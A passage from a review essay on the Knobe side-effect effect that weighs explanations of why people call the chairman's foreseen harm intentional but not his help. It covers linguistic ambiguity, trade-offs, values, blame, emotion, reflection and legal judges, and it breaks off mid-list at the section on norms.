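Sean Laurent and colleagues argued in 2021 that people understand the two questions differently. When asked whether the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, people take the question to be whether he chose to act knowing that harm would follow, but when asked whether he intentionally helped it, they take the question to be whether he was trying to help. This would make sense if we usually ask about harm to find out whether someone had fair warning, and about help to find out whether he meant well. On this view, both majority answers are correct, and they don't conflict because they answer different questions.

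The ambiguity view can be hard to distinguish from the view that moral judgment is part of a single concept of intentional action. On both views, a bad outcome lowers the standard from desire to foresight. Defining the word for people first should help separate the two. If the word is ambiguous, people who are told that "intentionally" means only "knowing that it would happen" should say "yes" to both stories, and people who are told that it means "aiming at it" should say "no" to both. If people understood a clear definition and still judged the two stories differently, that would count against ambiguity.

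### Examples that people made up themselves

Another way to find out what people mean by a word is to ask them for examples. In *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2015) asked 131 native English speakers to invent and explain three stories about a man doing something intentionally and three about a man doing something unintentionally. Student coders then sorted the 786 stories by their consequences.

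The intentional acts mostly turned out well and the unintentional ones badly. Among stories that involved other people, 55% of the intentional acts were good for them and 35% were bad, while 81% of the unintentional acts were bad for them. Skulmowski and colleagues take this as evidence that the Knobe effect doesn't extend to judgments of intentionality in general. They are right that bad outcomes don't always seem more intentional, but the finding doesn't conflict with the original experiment. Knobe asked how people classify a bad effect that the agent foresaw, whereas a typical invented story was about someone knocking a glass off the table at breakfast, which he neither foresaw nor wanted. If anything, the stories support Adams and Steadman's premise that we mostly use "unintentional" for mishaps that need an excuse.

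The reasons people gave are more useful for deciding between the two senses. When explaining why an act was intentional, they mentioned intention in 21% of cases, a decision in 19%, thinking about the act beforehand in 18% and desire in 15%. They mentioned knowing the consequences in only about 3%. Some people's reason for calling something unintentional was that it was a side effect or that the agent was indifferent to it, although neither reason was among the most common.

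The stories may understate how often people have foresight in mind when they use the word, because in most everyday examples knowledge goes without saying. When a man picks up the remote to change the channel, nobody mentions that he knew the channel would change. Thinking about an act beforehand usually includes thinking about its results. The coding was also difficult, and Skulmowski and colleagues had to replace half of their 16 original coders for not following the instructions. The stories suggest that intention and desire come to mind first when people think about ordinary intentional acts. They are much weaker evidence of which sense people use for a harm that someone foresaw and didn't want, because few everyday acts are like the chairman's decision.

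## Whether the two chairmen have the same attitude

The explanations based on language are compatible with readers thinking that the two chairmen have exactly the same state of mind. Both men say that they don't care about the environment and only want profit. But the same words can reveal different attitudes, because the chairman who says he doesn't care about harm has just heard an objection to his plan and overruled it, while the other has heard no objection and gives nothing up. "I don't care" shows that the first man is willing to do damage, but it shows little more than a lack of enthusiasm in the second.

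According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, people more often say that the harming chairman was "in favor of" the effect than that the helpful one was. If the chairmen's attitudes do differ, that would resolve the puzzle, because both majority answers could be correct even if whether someone acts intentionally depends only on his mind. But we would still need to know which attitude matters and how readers infer it.

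### Costs that an agent accepts

Edouard Machery proposes the trade-off hypothesis in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action: Philosophical and Experimental Issues* (2008). On this view, readers see the harm as a cost because it is bad and the chairman can't have the profit without it. They also assume that people incur costs intentionally in order to get benefits, so they judge the harm intentional. Helping the environment isn't a cost, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

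The main advantage of this explanation is that it doesn't depend on morality. Knobe and Mendlow had already found that when a company president approved a program that would raise sales in Massachusetts and lower them in New Jersey, 75% of people said she lowered the New Jersey sales intentionally. Lower sales in one state are an ordinary business loss, and nobody needs to blame her for them.

Machery tested his idea on 126 students with two stories about Joe, who wants the largest drink in the shop. In the extra-dollar story, he pays a dollar more than the drink used to cost. In the free-cup story, he learns that the drink comes in a commemorative cup, says he doesn't care about the cup, and buys the drink. Of those who read about the dollar, 95% said that Joe paid it intentionally, while 45% of those who read about the cup said that he obtained it intentionally. Most people in both groups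 rated what he did as neither blameworthy nor praiseworthy.

However, Joe's dollar is a means, not a side effect. Machery replies that the simplest explanation covers both cases, because people treat both the dollar and the environmental harm as costs. Phelan and Sarkissian (2009), in *Is the ‘Trade-off Hypothesis’ Worth Trading For?*, answer that people also use means that they don't see as costs. Someone who loves cycling and cycles to work still gets there by bicycle intentionally. We therefore need another explanation of why means count as intentional, and it will also cover Joe's dollar.

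Machery's second experiment used real side effects. John can save five workmen from a runaway trolley by diverting it. In one version this kills a workman on the side track, and in the other it also saves a dog, which John says he doesn't care about. Of 45 students, 56% said John intentionally caused the workman's death, whereas 23% of another 30 said he intentionally saved the dog. Separate groups mostly thought it appropriate for John to cause the death (81%) and to save the dog (93%). Machery argues that Knobe's explanation therefore predicts similar judgments of intentionality in the two versions, while his own predicts the difference he found.

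This argument doesn't work, because Knobe's explanation was about whether an outcome is *bad*, and a death can be bad even when causing it is appropriate. As Phelan and Sarkissian point out, Knobe would have predicted the same result. The stories also differ in that John says he doesn't care about the dog but says nothing about the workman.

### The lieutenant who cares

Phelan and Sarkissian also noticed that Machery leaves open who has to see the harm as a cost. If the agent does, the chairman is an odd example, because he says he doesn't care about the harm. If the reader does, Machery's explanation comes close to Knobe's, since seeing something as a cost already involves seeing it as bad.

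They tested both versions by rewriting Knobe's story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into enemy fire to take a hill. The lieutenant says either that he cares about his soldiers more than anyone or that he doesn't care what happens to them. The hill is either vital to the campaign or certain to be lost again almost immediately. Each of 294 students read one of the four stories and said whether the lieutenant intentionally caused the soldiers' deaths.

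| What the lieutenant says | Important goal | Unimportant goal |
|---|---|---|
| He cares about his soldiers | 45% | 71% |
| He doesn't care about them | 50% | 76% |

If the agent has to see a drawback, the share of "yes" answers should be higher for the caring lieutenant than for the uncaring one. It was slightly lower, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the reader has to see a drawback worth accepting, the share should be higher for the important hill than for the worthless one, but it was 26 points lower.

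Machery could say that all four stories describe trade-offs, because readers only have to see that the lieutenant wants the hill and that the deaths are bad. But the clearest trade-off, in which a man who loves his soldiers sacrifices some of them for a vital hill, still got the fewest "yes" answers. Similarly, in Machery's own trolley case, where an agent accepts a terrible harm for a very good reason, only about half of readers say that he brought it about intentionally. Mallon, in *Knobe versus Machery*, also reproduces the asymmetry in cases that can't plausibly be seen as trade-offs. So people don't always say that a harm accepted in a trade-off was brought about intentionally, and the asymmetry doesn't require a trade-off.

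The lieutenant's concern for his men made surprisingly little difference. Phelan and Sarkissian suggest that when the goal was worthless, readers didn't believe he cared, because a man who throws lives away for nothing can't care much about them. They also suggest that when the goal was vital, readers doubted his claim not to care, partly because looking after soldiers is a lieutenant's job. Both suggestions are plausible, but participants answered only the question about intentional action, so we don't know what they thought the lieutenant felt. If the suggestions are right, the experiment changed what he said about his soldiers much more than it changed the attitude readers attributed to him.

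### The chairman's lasting values

The philosopher Chandra Sripada thinks the attitudes that matter are the chairman's lasting values, not what he wants at the time. In *Mental state attributions and the side-effect effect* (2011), he distinguishes these values from desires, which are usually temporary wishes for something in particular. Someone can be against trade unions for years without ever wanting to harm one. Sripada thinks people are more likely to call an effect intentional when it fits the agent's lasting values than when it goes against them.

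On this account, readers infer from the chairman's "I don't care at all" that he has contempt for the environment. They can infer the same values in both stories, but harming the environment fits those values and helping it goes against them. His attitude to the *effect* therefore differs even if his character is the same.

To separate values from morality, Sripada varied what the chairman harms or helps. In each story, the chairman of Acme Software approves a program that will harm or help the organization next door, which is a charity that cleans up parks and streams, a chemical company that pollutes them, or a clinic that performs late-term abortions. Each of 450 online participants read one of the six stories and gave several ratings. The averages here are on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers mean that participants agreed with the statement or thought the outcome was bad.

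| Organization | Intentional: harm / help | Chairman desired it: harm / help | Outcome was bad: harm / help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1.11 / −1.91 | −0.12 / −2.17 | 2.20 / −1.89 |
| Chemical company | 0.60 / −1.37 | −0.37 / −1.80 | −0.55 / 0.09 |
| Clinic | 0.53 / −1.60 | 0.03 / −1.59 | 0.60 / −0.24 |

The chemical company is the most important case. On average, people thought that harming it was mildly *good*, and better than helping it, yet they rated the harm as much more intentional than the help. This is strong evidence against the idea that people call a side effect intentional simply because they think it is bad. Morality may still have some influence, since the gap in intentionality ratings was about a third smaller for the chemical company than for the charity.

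Sripada then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups can be explained by another rating. The chairman's perceived values accounted for 41% of the difference in the charity stories, 43% in the chemical stories and 62% in the clinic stories. His perceived desires accounted for 39%, 41% and 52%. Ratings of how bad the outcome was did not account for the difference in any of the three. Sripada and Sara Konrath had earlier analyzed the original chairman stories with a related method and found that perceived values and tendencies explained most of the asymmetry.

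The case for values over desires is therefore weak. It rests mainly on the harm stories, where people on average agreed that the chairman acted intentionally but not that he desired the harm. Sripada calls this agreement strong, although only one of the three averages is above 1 on a scale that goes up to 3. He also says that people significantly disagreed that the chairman desired to harm the chemical company, but the p-value was .06. Average desire ratings near zero may also come from a split, with half the people thinking that the chairman wanted the harm and half thinking that he didn't. Those who thought he wanted it could be the ones who called it intentional.

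The mediation analysis has a further difficulty. Sripada reversed the scale for the help stories to measure how well the outcome fitted the chairman's values. This is faithful to his account, but the measure would then differ between harm and help even if everyone saw the two chairmen as equally hostile. The evidence therefore has to come from differences among people who read the same story, and those differences have two possible explanations. People who see the chairman as hostile may conclude that he did the harm intentionally, or people who think he did it intentionally may conclude that he must be hostile.

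*The Problem of Intention and the Evaluative Properties of Effects* (Waleszczyński, Obidziński and Rejewska 2021) reports another objection, from Frank Hindriks. He argues that the account explains only the answers about help if an effect either fits someone's values or doesn't, and only the answers about harm if fit is a matter of degree. The worry about harm is that a man who merely doesn't care about the environment isn't against it, so harming it fits his values no better than helping it does. Sripada can answer this worry because his participants rated the harming chairman as clearly hostile to the organization next door.

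However, the reasons people give for their answers don't support Sripada's view. When Sripada and Konrath showed participants both chairman stories and asked why judgments about them differ, most pointed to moral factors such as the badness of the harm. Sripada suggests that people judge the chairman's values without being aware of it. That may be true, but we would also expect these explanations if moral factors were responsible.

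### Desire and the choice of words

Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle defend the older idea that people look for a desire. In the first four of the six studies in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010), they found that judgments of intentionality varied with how much the agent desired the outcome, for both moral and nonmoral actions. In the last two, people who could choose among several descriptions preferred "knowingly" and rarely chose "intentionally", even when the act was immoral.

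On this view, the harming chairman seems to want the effect at least a little more than the helpful one. Sripada's figures support that much. In all three pairs of stories, people rated the chairman's desire for harm 1.4 to 2.1 points higher than his desire for help, although he said the same thing about both.

Guglielmo and Malle conclude that blameworthiness doesn't affect judgments of intentionality at all, but this kind of evidence can't establish that. Judgments can follow desire closely and still depend on something else as well. Also, people asked to choose among descriptions pick the one they think fits best, so someone who picks "knowingly" needn't think that "intentionally" is false.

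If people's judgments depend on how much the agent seems to want the harm, they should be less willing to call it intentional when the agent regrets it. The caring lieutenant is a problem for this prediction, but perhaps not a serious one. Regret should matter only when readers believe it, and they may doubt the lieutenant's because he orders the attack anyway.

### How much the reader cares

The people judging the chairman also have attitudes. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Intensity of Caring About an Action’s Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor’s Intentions*, measured how much Chinese students themselves cared about the thing affected, rather than how much the agent seemed to care. Students picked, from nine unwelcome events, the one they would care about most and the one they would care about least. They then judged a story about each, with some students reading only harmful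 versions and others only helpful ones.

In stories about the things students cared about most, 55% called the harm intentional and 8% called the help intentional. In stories about the things they cared about least, the figures were 22% and 24%, so the asymmetry disappeared. But the stories also differed in subject. Almost half of the students cared most about losing their own job opportunities, and half cared least about relations between two companies. A story about lost jobs may simply describe a more serious harm than one about company relations.

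In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the original chairman stories to all 81 participants. They grouped the participants by where they ranked harm to the environment among the nine events.

| How much the reader cares about the environment | Harm intentional | Help intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Low (15 people) | 13% | 20% |
| Moderate (50 people) | 34% | 6% |
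| High (16 people) | 63% | 6% |

The outer groups are tiny, and the 13% is two people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The trend for harm is still fairly convincing, because Liao and colleagues estimate that each step up in caring multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.6). Everyone read the same words from the same chairman, so either readers who care more see a worse attitude in him, or they need less evidence of a bad attitude before they call the harm intentional.

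### Weighing the main effect against the side effect

The 26-point difference between the vital hill and the worthless one suggests that readers also consider what the agent gets in return. Waleszczyński and colleagues build their explanation on this, arguing that judgments depend mainly on how the moral value of the main effect compares with that of the side effect, together with any influence the side effect has on the main effect. They deny that either the agent's attitude to the side effect or social expectations about that attitude determines the judgment.

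The chairman story is then a rather special case, because it sets serious harm to the environment against extra profit, which has little moral weight. Waleszczyński and colleagues had earlier found that people sometimes call even a *good* side effect intentional when the agent doesn't care about it. Machery's account has trouble explaining this, because a good side effect isn't a cost. Sripada's does too, unless readers think the agent secretly values the effect.

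Their account needs a way to weigh one effect against another. They acknowledge that this is difficult and rely on prevailing opinions about which effects matter more. Researchers who choose the weights themselves risk choosing ones that fit participants' answers. It would be better to have one group of participants rate how important the two effects are and another group judge whether the side effect was intentional.

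Readers may also compare the value of the main effect with that of the side effect to work out the agent's attitude. We can tell how little a commander values his soldiers by how little he will accept in exchange for their lives. A commander who loves his soldiers might sacrifice them for a vital hill, but not for a worthless one. If readers reason like this, the value of the main effect matters because it is evidence of what the agent thinks of the side effect.

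### Whether readers infer the attitude from the harm

Readers have to infer the chairman's attitude, and one obvious clue is how bad his action is. Perceived attitude could therefore explain the asymmetry and still depend on an earlier moral judgment. People might judge the harm to be bad, conclude that anyone who goes ahead with it must be hostile, and only then call it intentional.

Sripada tested one form of this idea by asking participants about their own values. If people read hostility into the chairman because they disapprove of what he does, supporters of the organization should see him as more hostile to it. The correlations were all in that direction but tiny (.03 for the charity, .16 for the chemical company and .08 for the clinic). The clinic is the best test because participants' opinions about it varied widely.

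This seems to conflict with Liao and colleagues' result. If readers' own concerns change whether they call the harm intentional but not what attitude they see in the agent, then perceived attitude can't be the whole explanation. But the two studies used different stories, populations and measures, so they may not conflict. A single experiment could settle this by measuring how much each reader cares, what attitude they see in the chairman, and whether they call the harm intentional.

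Measuring attitudes will never fully show which judgment comes first, so researchers also need to vary the agent's attitude in the story. Phelan and Sarkissian changed what the lieutenant said, but readers could disbelieve his words. Evidence from the agent's past would be harder to dismiss. For example, one chairman might have given his own money to clean up rivers for ten years, while another might have spent ten years lobbying against protecting them. Readers would rate the chairman's attitude to the environment before they learned what his program would do, and again afterwards.

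If participants judge intentionality by the chairman's attitude, they should call help more intentional than harm for the chairman who gave money, the reverse of the usual pattern, because helping the environment fits his values and harming it doesn't. If the badness of the outcome affects the judgment directly, they should call his harm more intentional than his perceived attitude would predict. A lower second rating of his attitude after he causes harm would show that participants revise their view of him because of what he did. Some participants should skip the first rating, since giving it might push them to keep their later answers consistent with it.

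Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) came close to this kind of test in *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?* by manipulating the attitude that readers expect an agent to have by default. Across six experiments, changes in that expected attitude explained judgments of intentionality better than blame did.

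## Whether blame and emotion distort the judgment

If readers see a worse attitude in the harmful chairman, they may be judging his mind sensibly. On the distortion view, however, people want to blame him, and this leads them to call the harm intentional when the story gives them no good reason to. Proft and colleagues' findings count against this view, but much other evidence bears on it, and it is the best-known account on which the majority is wrong to call the harm intentional.

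### How blame could change the judgment

The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer thinks that people often blame someone before, rather than after, they work out what he did, what he knew, what he was trying to do and whether he has an excuse, although we usually think of blame as the last step. As Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017) summarize his argument in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, it was useful for our ancestors to spot wrongdoers quickly, so we blame first and look for excuses later.

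Nadelhoffer took the mechanism from the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model. In this model, blame depends on how much control we think the person had. We judge control by three links: between his mind and his behavior, between his behavior and the outcome, and between his mind and the outcome. But we also react to the person and the outcome as good or bad, often before we have examined any of these links. Alicke calls these reactions "spontaneous evaluations". A strongly negative one makes us want to blame the person, and we then exaggerate the evidence that he was in control. Applied to the chairman, the process goes like this:

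1. The reader learns that the chairman brushed aside a warning and that the environment was harmed, and reacts badly to both.
2. This reaction makes the reader want to blame him.
3. Blaming him fully seems to require that he did the harm intentionally.
4. The story says that he only wanted profit, but also that he knew about the harm and went ahead.
5. The reader treats this knowledge as enough and says that he harmed the environment intentionally.

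The helpful chairman doesn't make anyone want to blame him, so readers apply their usual standard and notice that he wasn't trying to help.

If people called the harm intentional because they already blamed the person who caused it, they would be making an error by their own standards, not just by a philosopher's definition. Their answers about help show that they don't normally think knowing about a side effect is enough to make it intentional. They also treat acting intentionally as a reason for blame, so using blame to decide whether he acted intentionally would be circular. A referee would make the same mistake if he concluded that a foul was deliberate because he had already decided that the player deserved to be sent off.

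However, people don't seem to disown the influence of morality when they notice it, since most of Sripada and Konrath's participants gave moral reasons for the difference between their two answers. Nadelhoffer could reply that people are good at rationalizing their answers, but someone who thought morality was irrelevant to the question would be unlikely to use it to justify their answers.

Evidence about character fits the distortion view better. Nadelhoffer's *Bad acts, blameworthy agents, and intentional actions* (2006) found that the character of the defendant and the victim can affect whether people think a harm was intentional, and a later replication succeeded. Strohmaier and Kneer's *Are Bad People More Culpable?* found, across five experiments with 1,446 participants, that people judged morally bad directors to have caused a harmful side effect more intentionally than morally good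 ones, and legal professionals did the same.

But bad character may be evidence about someone's mind as well as a reason to dislike him. *Moral judgment as information processing* makes this point using an American rule of evidence. The rule forbids lawyers to use a defendant's other misdeeds to show that he has a bad character and so probably committed the crime, but it lets them use those misdeeds to show his motive, intent or knowledge. To show distortion, researchers need a case in which the moral information is not evidence about the agent's mind but still changes the judgment.

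Another way to test Alicke's model is to ask whether a worse outcome increases blame directly. In one set of experiments, a man shoots an intruder who turns out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. People thought he had been more negligent when the victim was the boyfriend, and blamed him more. If people blame first and justify it later, the outcome should still affect blame after researchers control for perceived negligence. According to the same review, it did so in only one of four studies. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe work by Kneer and Machery that found a direct effect on punishment, as well as an indirect one through perceived negligence. The evidence for a direct effect is therefore mixed, and it concerns negligence, which may not work like intentionality.

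### Evidence about emotion

Many writers have assumed that the wish to blame comes from emotion, although Alicke's model doesn't require this. If they are right, people with blunted emotions should be less likely to call the harm intentional.

In *Does emotion mediate the relationship between an action's moral status and its intentional status?*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2006) gave both chairman stories to seven patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or its connections. This region, low in the front of the brain, is important for normal emotional responses, and all seven patients had abnormal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. The researchers compared the patients with 936 healthy people who answered online.

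All seven patients said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and two said that he helped it intentionally. Among the healthy participants, 80% called the harm intentional and 9% called the help intentional. Five of the seven patients (71%) and 72% of the healthy participants gave the usual pair of answers, calling the harm intentional but not the help. The other two patients called both intentional, which is not the departure from the usual pattern that the emotion hypothesis predicts.

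With only seven patients, however, the study could have missed a moderate reduction in their willingness to call the harm intentional, because seven out of seven is compatible with a true rate as low as 59%. Young and colleagues also report that the patients' answers to the two stories differed significantly (p = .021), but their test treats the answers as if they came from fourteen different people. A test that accounts for each patient judging both stories gives p = .06.

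The patients' normal answers are still surprising, because similar damage does affect other moral judgments. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) found that six patients gave abnormally "utilitarian" answers to moral dilemmas and were unusually willing to accept harm for a greater good. *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) reports that such damage also affects how patients judge people who meant to do harm.

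In *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015) concluded instead that emotion makes people call harm intentional, while something else makes them deny that help is intentional. In one experiment, 386 people judged both chairman stories and a neutral one, in which the chairman knows that his plan will turn the product yellow and doesn't care. They also rated how strongly they reacted to each effect. People who reacted more strongly to the harm rated it as more intentional, but the strength of people's reactions made no difference to their answers about the help or the color. They reacted far less to the yellow product than to the help, yet rated the color change as more intentional, so the strength of their emotions can't explain the whole pattern.

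The researchers then scanned the brains of 20 people reading 40 pairs of stories, and included 16 of the people in the analysis. Afterwards, the participants rated their emotional reaction to each story, how common the agent's behavior was, and how much blame or credit he deserved. More negative reactions went with higher ratings of intentionality for bad side effects but not for good ones. Participants rated good side effects, but not bad ones, as less intentional when they thought few people would act as the agent did.

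In the harm stories, the data also fitted a chain from emotion to blame to intentionality better than one from emotion to intentionality to blame. Of all the results in these studies, this comes closest to directly supporting the distortion view. But participants judged intentionality before they rated their emotions and blame, so their earlier answers may have affected the later ones.

Ngo and colleagues found further support in the amygdala, a brain structure closely associated with emotion. People with more activity there reported more negative reactions to harm and called it more intentional. This evidence is weak because it comes from comparing only 16 people. The researchers had also selected the parts of the amygdala whose activity was already related to intentionality ratings, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

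Díaz and colleagues suspected that anger might be the important emotion. Neither patients with ventromedial damage nor psychopaths lack anger, and a study of adolescents with psychopathic traits had also found the usual asymmetry. They tested the idea in three experiments:

- In the first, 141 people rated how easily they get angry and then judged one chairman story. Among those who read about the harm, people who get angry easily called it slightly *less* intentional (r = −.27).
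- In the second, 238 people wrote about something that had made them extremely angry or about shopping for groceries, and then judged both stories. The asymmetry was about the same in both groups.
- In the third, 215 people wrote about something that made them angry, something that amused them or grocery shopping. They then judged a city planner whose plan to reduce pollution raises joblessness and a lieutenant whose strategy gets soldiers killed. The writing task made no significant difference to how intentional they thought the harm was (p = .53).

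The second experiment wasn't a very sensitive test, because the typical participant already gave the harm the highest possible rating and anger could hardly have raised it. The third experiment avoided this problem by using stories in which the agent has a good aim, which typically got ratings of 6 out of 8. But in both experiments people were angry about something in their own lives. The results suggest that this kind of anger doesn't affect judgments about the chairman, but they leave open whether anger *at the chairman* does. The paper's subtitle says that affect "does not mediate" the influence of morality, but the researchers didn't run a formal mediation analysis.

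These findings can be reconciled. Ngo and colleagues point out that the patients' amygdalas were intact, so they may still have had the relevant emotional responses. Díaz and colleagues suggest that people who rate how harm to the environment makes them feel may be reporting that they think it is bad, not that they are upset. In that case, the ratings would correlate with judgments of intentionality even if people felt little emotion. More serious harm could also increase both people's emotions and their judgments of intentionality without either affecting the other.

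If emotion doesn't distort the judgment, a "cold" wish to blame might. Díaz and colleagues favor this possibility because judgments of blame or responsibility correlated with judgments of intentionality in all three experiments, at .57 to .68 in the harm stories. But the same correlations would appear if people blamed the agent because they thought he acted intentionally.

### Whether reflection removes the asymmetry

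If the distortion view is right, reflection should correct the bias, so reflective people should call the harm less intentional than others do, and people too distracted to reflect should call it more intentional. Ángel Pinillos and colleagues found a smaller asymmetry among people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Ngo and colleagues failed to replicate this.

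Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Process model*, tested distraction directly. Participants memorized a pattern of dots, judged a story while holding the pattern in mind, and then picked it out from four options. The stories described either bad side effects, such as a farmer's pesticide damaging his neighbor's crop, or good ones. A control group judged the stories without the memory task. The first experiment had 195 participants. The second had 233, and distracted participants also had to answer within six seconds. Its average ratings, from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely), were:

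| Side effect | No distraction | Easy pattern | Hard pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 4.97 | 5.13 | 5.46 |
| Good | 2.84 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| Difference | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Distraction made the asymmetry larger, mainly by lowering the ratings for good side effects. The small rise for bad ones was not statistically significant. The first experiment had the same result, with ratings for good side effects falling from 3.30 to about 2.1 and no significant change for bad ones. Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that ratings for bad side effects were already too high to rise much, but they averaged about 5 out of 7, so they could still have risen a fair amount.

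The distortion view doesn't predict this. If the help wasn't intentional, people answered more accurately when distracted than when they had time to think. The result is easier to explain if people's first reaction is to refuse credit to someone who doesn't care about doing good, and some of them then reconsider. Wagner's idea that both chairmen acted intentionally would fit this explanation.

However, the groups weren't perfectly comparable. The researchers excluded 28 people from the first experiment for failing the memory task, and 43 from the second for failing it or missing the deadline. The control groups faced neither requirement, so these exclusions removed less attentive people only from the distracted groups.

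In *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025) asked 172 people to judge either eight bad side effects or eight good ones, and to fill in questionnaires about how they usually think. People who described themselves as more rational (r = −.34) or more open-minded (r = −.32) rated bad side effects as less intentional. Those who took longer to answer also gave lower ratings. None of these measures was related to judgments of good side effects.

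These results fit the distortion view, but each thinking style accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. The study also tested reasoning by asking people to judge whether believable conclusions followed logically. Scores weren't significantly related to ratings of intentionality, but the correlation (−.20) was in the direction the distortion view predicts, so a larger study might find a significant relationship. For now, the clearest evidence is about how people describe their own thinking, not how well they reason. People who describe their thinking differently may also differ in other ways, such as what they mean by "intentionally".

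In both studies, more reflection goes with a smaller asymmetry. More reflective people give lower ratings for harm, while people with time to think give higher ratings for help. Only the first result is what we would expect if people were making an error about harm, and that evidence is correlational. Even without distraction, people in the second experiment rated bad side effects about two points higher than good ones, so a chance to think clearly doesn't remove the effect.

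### Professional judges

If the effect is a mistake, people with long training in judging intent might avoid it. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, gave both chairman stories to 36 French judges, who averaged about 17 years' experience. They chose France because professionals decide nearly all criminal trials there.

Most of the judges (86%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 11% said that he helped it intentionally. The order of the stories made no significant difference, and 78% of the judges answered the two differently. A separate group of 59 French lawyers showed a smaller asymmetry, with 59% calling the harm intentional and 21% the help. Only about a third of the judges contacted took part, so the exact figures may not hold for French judges generally. But legal experience clearly doesn't make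 people immune to the asymmetry.

This matters because criminal law often depends on the defendant's state of mind, or *mens rea* ("guilty mind"). The Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, distinguishes acting with the *purpose* of causing a result from acting with the *knowledge* that it will happen. The chairman had knowledge but not purpose. If an offence requires purpose, a court that treats his knowledge as intent could convict him of an offence he didn't commit. If the offence requires only knowledge, the mistake doesn't affect his guilt, though it might affect his sentence. Bourgeois Gironde and Kneer explain in *Intention, cause, et responsabilité* that in French law, too, intention helps to define criminal offences, and that it separates intentional from unintentional fault in civil cases.

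The asymmetry could cause injustice even though nobody goes on trial for helping the environment, because, as Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out, people also disagree about harmful side effects. Most accept knowledge as enough for intent, but a minority require a desire, so two defendants with the same state of mind could get different verdicts depending on who hears their cases. Court instructions may not solve this, because most of the studies they review found that jurors have trouble telling the legal categories apart even when instructed.

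We can't tell from the judges' answers whether the asymmetry is an error. Someone who thinks morality is part of the concept of intentional action can say that experts and the public agree, so the law should change, while Nadelhoffer can say that judges have the same bias as everyone else. To test between these views, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde ran a second experiment in which the side effect was always bad but varied in severity. The law might reasonably treat knowledge as enough for intent when the outcome is bad, but it would be much stranger if the value of a vase affected whether someone broke it intentionally.

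Another 32 French judges read about a mayor who builds a highway although he knows that it will harm the environment. The construction temporarily disturbs the animals in the area in one version and kills them in the other. On a seven-point scale, the judges' average agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment was 3.33 in the mild version and 5.18 in the severe one, and blame rose by a similar amount.

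Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde conclude that judges find intent more readily when the harm is worse. But in the mild version everything went back to normal, so the judges may have doubted that the mayor harmed the environment at all. Someone who thinks no real harm occurred will disagree that he harmed it intentionally, whatever she thinks about his state of mind. It would have been better to compare two clearly harmful outcomes. Strohmaier and Kneer's five experiments found only limited and inconsistent effects of severity, so the severity effect is weaker evidence of distortion than the effect of bad character.

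The experiments don't show what judges do in court. The questionnaire used the ordinary word for "intentional", and nobody told the judges to answer as they would in a trial. A judge might call the chairman's harm intentional in conversation and still apply a stricter legal definition when deciding a case.

### Cases without blame

The main objection to the distortion view is that the asymmetry also appears when there is little or nothing to blame anyone for. People tended to say that the lost sales in New Jersey and the harm to the polluting chemical company in Sripada's experiment were intentional. Similar results appear when someone breaks a nonmoral rule, such as a dress code. If another process explains these cases, it might also explain judgments about the chairman without any appeal to blame.

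Knobe and Mendlow used the New Jersey case against Nadelhoffer, who answered them in *Blame, Badness, and Intentional Action* (2004). A distortion theorist could reply that a negative reaction can affect our judgment before it becomes blame. In Alicke's model, we can react to a person's attitude or behavior as well as to the outcome. Readers might be glad that the polluter suffered and still dislike a man who doesn't care what he does to the company next door. Researchers could test this by measuring what participants think of the agent as well as whether they think the outcome is bad.

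But this reply makes the view harder to refute. If even slight disapproval is enough, it's difficult to find a case that certainly involves none. The view also becomes hard to distinguish from Knobe's, since on both, seeing something as bad makes people more likely to call it intentional. The two would differ only on whether this is a mistake. *Moral judgment as information processing* similarly objects that Alicke's model allows first reactions, blame and judgments about the agent's mind to be connected in so many ways that it can accommodate almost any pattern of results.

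A more modest reply is that blame adds to an asymmetry with another source. This is consistent with Sripada's experiment, where the gap was smaller for the chemical company than for the charity. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde also cite a study by Cova and others in which moral considerations still affected judgments of intentionality after the researchers accounted for other explanations, such as the agent's perceived desires and values. If this reply is right, the wish to blame the chairman might lead some people to call the harm intentional when they otherwise wouldn't, but the asymmetry would exist without it.

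## Norms and default expectations

If the asymmetry would exist even without a wish to blame anyone, the people who show it may not be making a mistake. Knobe argued in 2010 that moral considerations are part of people's competence with the concept of intentional action, their underlying grasp of how to apply it. Part of his argument was by elimination. If the asymmetry came from something that interferes with this competence, such as a wish to blame the chairman or a worry about seeming to excuse him, it should disappear once researchers remove the interference, and Knobe thought nobody had managed to make it disappear. Even if he was right about that, he still had to explain how a competent speaker could give opposite answers about two men who seem to have the same attitude.

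### The attitude people expect

Pettit and Knobe (2009), in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, start from a cup of coffee and a cup of beer, both at room temperature. People would probably call the coffee cold and the beer warm, because coffee should be hotter than that and beer should be colder. Pettit and Knobe think we judge attitudes in much the same way:

1. We place the agent's attitude to an effect on a scale that runs from strongly opposed to strongly in favor.
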